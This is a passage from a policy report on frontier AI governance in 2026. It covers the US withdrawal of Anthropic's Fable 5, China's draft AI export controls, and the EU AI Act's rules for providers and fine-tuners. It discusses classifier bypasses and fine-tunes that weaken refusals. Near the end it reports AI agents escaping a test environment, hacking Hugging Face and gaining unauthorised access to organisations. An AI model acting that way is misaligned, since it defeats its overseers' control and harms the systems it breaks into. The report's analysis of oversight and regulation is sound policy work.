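The recall and the repair could not have affected downloaded copies of Kimi K2.7, which found the same flaws. This limit became more important in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests. No government can withdraw K3.1 Pro worldwide, as the US government did in June with a model that had those abilities but was behind classifiers.

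The shutdown also led Anthropic to propose a common scale for how serious a bypass is, which it drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic would score each bypass on four questions:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily attackers could learn of it

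A bypass that scores zero on the first question counts as informational, the lowest class, whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's finding would fall into this class, because weaker models could do the same.

Such a scale could have given both sides a more precise question to debate than whether Fable was a weapon. But existing tools include open-weight models, so a bypass in a closed model scores lower each time a capable open-weight model is released. A method that unlocked Mythos-level hacking would have been extremely serious in June. By December its score might be much lower, even though it would help an attacker just as much.

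### What importers lost

Foreign customers lost access to Fable within hours of the US government's order. They had not elected that government, could not read the confidential letter behind the order, and had no official to appeal to. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, who wrote that British researchers had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it. American customers also lost Fable, but more than 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Foreign organisations in the same early-access programme were still waiting on 30 June, when Anthropic was discussing restoring their access with the government.

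The practical damage was probably limited. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, and they could return to Opus 4.8. Some may still have had trouble. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that some companies' software switches automatically to the newest model, so staff might not know which of their tools had been using Fable. Shutting down a model that hospitals had used for two years would be much more serious, and nothing in the government's legal argument would prevent it.

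A disconnected installation of Fable, like those of Gemini in Singapore, would have kept running through the shutdown, but it would have lacked the new classifier until someone on site installed it.

### How foreign governments and customers reacted

Two days after the order, the European Commission said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said Europe was "not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). Carns used the shutdown to argue that Britain needed its own advanced AI, and French President Emmanuel Macron promoted a joint effort with India. At their summit that week, the G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced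 models (Grenada Chronicle). The scheme would make access more predictable for the countries included, but the United States would presumably still decide which countries counted as trusted.

The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, described the order in *Dependence Day?* (2026) as another step towards making it normal for countries to cut off foreign services. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejects the idea that the United States deliberately used a "kill switch" against Europe. He thinks the order may have been a response, perhaps a disproportionate one, to a real security concern. Americans lost access too, and the order ended in under three weeks, which supports his view of the intent. Even so, an order like this would cut off a European hospital that used the model, whatever the motive.

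Researchers also disagreed about the remedy. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy found it striking that one foreign order could remove a model overnight. He argued that digital sovereignty does not require self-sufficiency, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

These are all statements and plans. Press reports from June describe allies calling for domestic AI, but they don't document any government or company replacing Claude with an open-weight or domestic model because of the order. Some may well have done so, since a company that switched to Qwen would have little reason to announce it. However, the easiest replacement was another closed American model, which the same department could restrict in the same way.

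### China's draft export list

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies and is partly meant to prevent misuse, such as the automatic creation of malicious software. It would ban some exports, including models trained on what China classes as core national data, and require licences for others.

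According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a model would need a licence if it took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, had at least 2 trillion weights, ranked among the world's ten most capable models, or was trained on data that China classes as important. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are both above the size threshold.

The draft treats access in almost the opposite way from the American order. Foreigners could keep using even restricted models through an API, a website or an app. The controls would apply when a Chinese company sold a technology abroad, licensed it for use there, came under foreign control or installed an unpublished restricted model on servers in another country.

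| Way of using a model abroad | American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | China's draft, for restricted models |
|---|---|---|
| API, website or app | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| Unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| New release of open weights | Did not arise, as Anthropic keeps its weights | Automatic licence |
| Weights already public | None existed | Outside the controls |

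A Kenyan hospital could therefore keep using DeepSeek through its API or from a downloaded copy. If a Kenyan bank wanted to run ERNIE 5.0 on its own servers, the model's Chinese developer, Baidu, would need to get a licence, because the model is also above the size limit and its weights are not public.

The commerce ministry said that automatic licences for open releases would come through almost as soon as companies applied (央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026)). Even so, requiring a licence would let the government learn of a release beforehand, the only time it can stop one. The government could also later make the licences harder to get or end the exemption for APIs. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

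Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and by early December the government did not appear to have published a final list. Under a part that already applies, companies have had to register since 16 October before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad or licensing them for use there, and the commerce ministry can also require registration in other cases (商务部 (2026)). ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a 22 October announcement by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. The announcement came six days after the rule took effect, so registration does not seem to have delayed either company for long.

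## The European Union's rules for those who import or modify a model

The American and Chinese export controls come from the governments of the developers' countries, whereas the European Union (EU) regulates models as an importer. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on whoever supplies a model or an AI product to people in the EU, wherever the supplier is based and whatever the developer's licence allows. These duties are lightest for companies that make small changes to a downloaded model, although such changes can weaken the model's refusals.

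### Who counts as a provider

The Act has separate rules for models and for systems, which are products built around a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The provider of a model is whoever develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name, even free of charge.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, applies these rules. It normally considers a model general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ calculations and the model can generate language, images or video. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that at least 201 models exceeded that level. The guidelines don't bind providers, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret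 the rules.

A developer can place a model on the market through an API, a cloud company, a public download or a copy on a customer's own machines. An air-gapped installation like Singapore's would therefore count as placing the model on the market if it were in Germany. A developer who uploads a model to another company's repository is still the provider.

Providers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause serious harm on a large scale. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A provider can dispute the classification, but the Commission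 won't accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe. That seems sensible, because people can easily remove refusals from downloaded weights.

### The authorised representative and the open-source exemption

A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the EU market. The representative checks that the developer has prepared the documentation and met its other duties, and keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*. Authorities may contact the representative in addition to the developer or instead of it (Steptoe's *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose AI models* (2024)). This gives authorities a contact inside the EU, but a representative such as a law firm can't retrain the developer's model.

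Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and from having to appoint a representative, unless they pose systemic risk. Their providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and basic information about the model, charge nothing for it, and let anyone use, change and share it. The European Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, but not a requirement that very large services obtain a separate licence. Llama's terms include such a requirement, so they would not qualify.

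The exemption spares small developers paperwork, but it also lets a Chinese company release a model below the systemic-risk level under the MIT licence without giving European authorities a local contact. Above that level, the provider of an openly licensed model has the same duties as the provider of a closed one.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if its changes take more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The threshold is a fraction because fine-tuning on the same data takes more computing on a larger model.

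Suppose a hospital in Lyon downloads a model with 70 billion weights that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. By a common estimate, training takes about six calculations per weight for each token:

- **Original training:** 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations
- **Threshold:** one third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴
- **The hospital's fine-tuning:** 10,000 case notes of 1,000 tokens each, used three times, make 30 million tokens and take about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ calculations

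The hospital would need to do about 167,000 times as much training to become a provider, but even a fine-tune this small can weaken a model's refusals.

If the hospital doesn't know how much computing the original took and can't estimate it, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²³ calculations for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The hospital would still be far below either. But a company that retrained the same model on 200 billion tokens, as AI Singapore did with its third-generation models, would use about 8.4 × 10²² calculations. That is 4 percent of the normal threshold but two and a half times the fixed one for ordinary models. The company's duties could therefore depend on whether the original developer had disclosed enough to estimate the computing it used.

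A modifier that becomes a provider must document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full duties to test the new model and reduce its risks. When it issued the guidelines, the European Commission acknowledged that few modifications were likely to reach the threshold.

The test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the amount of computing used is only an indicator of that. Removing the refusals from a very capable model arguably changes its systemic risk, even if it takes ten minutes. But the Commission seems unlikely to pursue that argument, because its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

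The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the developer of a model with systemic risk should anticipate smaller modifications, including those that remove refusals. No provider of a less powerful model has an equivalent duty.

### Duties that come with the product

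A company can have duties for a product even if it is not the provider of the model inside it. The Act classes some systems as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. A recruitment company in Milan that builds a high-risk hiring system on Alibaba's Qwen is the system's provider, even if it does not change the weights. It will have to manage risks, test accuracy and security, and arrange human oversight. The hospital's tool for summarising notes might not be high-risk, but one that recommended treatment could be if it counted as a medical device.

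These duties cover behaviour as well as documents, but mainly behaviour relevant to the product's purpose. The Milan company would need to check whether Qwen treated women's applications unfairly, but would have less reason to check whether the model still refused to write malware.

The company also needs a written agreement with whoever supplies the model that covers the information and technical access required for compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, exempts suppliers of free open-source tools from this rule but not suppliers of general-purpose models. The company may therefore need an agreement with Alibaba even though it only downloaded a file. The amendments also added fines for breaking these cooperation rules.

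An "importer" under the Act is someone in the EU who markets an AI system under a foreign company's name, which is a narrower meaning than in this report. An importer of a high-risk system will have to check that the foreign provider has assessed it, documented it and appointed a representative. A company that only uses the system will have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring how it runs.

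All these high-risk duties have been postponed to 2027 and 2028. Since 2 December 2026, a different rule has banned systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification. The regulation lists refusal training, content filters and abuse detection as examples of safeguards.

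This rule has no computing threshold, so someone who markets a small fine-tune as an app for undressing people in photographs can break it. It is less clear how far the rule makes the original developer responsible. Developers must take account of foreseeable ways round their safeguards, but only those that don't require significant technical modification. A court might have to decide whether running a free tool for ten minutes counts as significant technical modification. Under the regulation, which corrections are reasonable also depends partly on the developer's release method, such as an open-source release.

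### Llama 4's European exclusion

A developer can also try to avoid European duties by excluding the EU. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* does not license the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people living in the EU or companies based there. Europeans may still use products that contain these models. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* suggests that the AI Act was the reason. When Meta withheld an earlier model in 2024, it more broadly blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*.

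Meta also says that companies based outside the EU may sell products containing the models there. A Korean company could therefore build an app on Llama 4 and sell it in Berlin, while a Berlin company had no licence to build the same app. The exclusion kept European companies from lawfully adapting or studying the models on their own machines, but it was never meant to keep the models from European users.

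It probably doesn't free Meta from the Act either. If a developer clearly excludes all distribution and use in the EU, then under the guidelines, the company that brings the model there becomes its provider. The Korean company would then be responsible for a model it hadn't trained. But Meta expressly allows European use through other companies' products, so it would probably remain the provider.

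There is little evidence on whether European companies obeyed the exclusion. Hugging Face blocked downloads of the earlier Llama 3.2 multimodal models in the EU, according to Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, but such a block doesn't stop anyone from getting a copy elsewhere. The scan of exposed Ollama hosts doesn't show whether any hosts in Europe ran an excluded model.

In July 2026 Meta renamed its online service, the Llama API, and dropped the service's ban on multimodal access from the EU, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026). The change applies to models on Meta's servers, not to the licence for downloaded weights.

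### What authorities enforce in December 2026

The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not the duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models placed on the market since 2 August 2025 | Apply now; the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026 |
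| The same duties for older models, such as DeepSeek's original R1 | Providers must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The August 2027 deadline for older models may also cover new versions of them, because the Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large initial training run as the same model. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules for them take effect are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

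The Commission enforces the model rules through its AI Office. It can demand information, test models, order changes and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and expected providers to have their documentation ready and a representative in place. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency.

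The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their AI agents. That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before release.

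In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December it did not appear to have done so, fined a foreign developer under the model rules, or acted against anyone for modifying a model. The names of most companies that received requests do not seem to be public, so it is unclear whether Chinese developers were among them.

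*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes complaints about the slow pace of enforcement and the resources behind it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. National authorities, which will enforce most of the high-risk rules, have also been slow. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their contact points, according to the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

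### Whether the duties fall on the right people

The best argument for the EU's approach is that it doesn't depend on the developer's willingness or ability to enforce a licence. Meta could do little about ChatBIT, whereas a European authority can act against the company that sells a product built on a foreign model. That company has an address, assets and customers in the EU, and the authority doesn't need to prove that the company accepted any licence terms. A large foreign developer that wants European customers also has a reason to cooperate.

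The approach is much less effective against people who don't want authorities to find them. Those who publish models with the refusals removed can use pseudonyms, and most will have used far too little computing to become providers. Some may also be outside the model rules because the rules cover only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

Small companies may not know which foreign model is inside their software. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, reports that regulators worry about companies unwittingly relying on Chinese models through open-source software. Lowering the one-third threshold would make more of these companies responsible, but many couldn't test a model properly. The hospital in Lyon might respond by abandoning its adapted model and sending its case notes to a foreign company's API instead.

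For models without systemic risk, the model duties also cover documents and copyright, not how the model behaves. A developer could meet all of them even if its model answered every request for malware. Since modifiers below the threshold don't have to document their changes, the next user may not learn that refusals have weakened. The EU could address this more directly by requiring anyone who commercially distributes a modified model to publish the results of a standard refusal test. This would be much less of a burden than the full duties of a provider.

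The ban on sexual images goes further by requiring effective safeguards regardless of how much computing went into the model. Legislators could extend this approach to other kinds of misuse, but they would first have to agree on what a model should refuse. Agreement is relatively easy for child sexual abuse material but would be harder for hacking, where the same request can be innocent or criminal.
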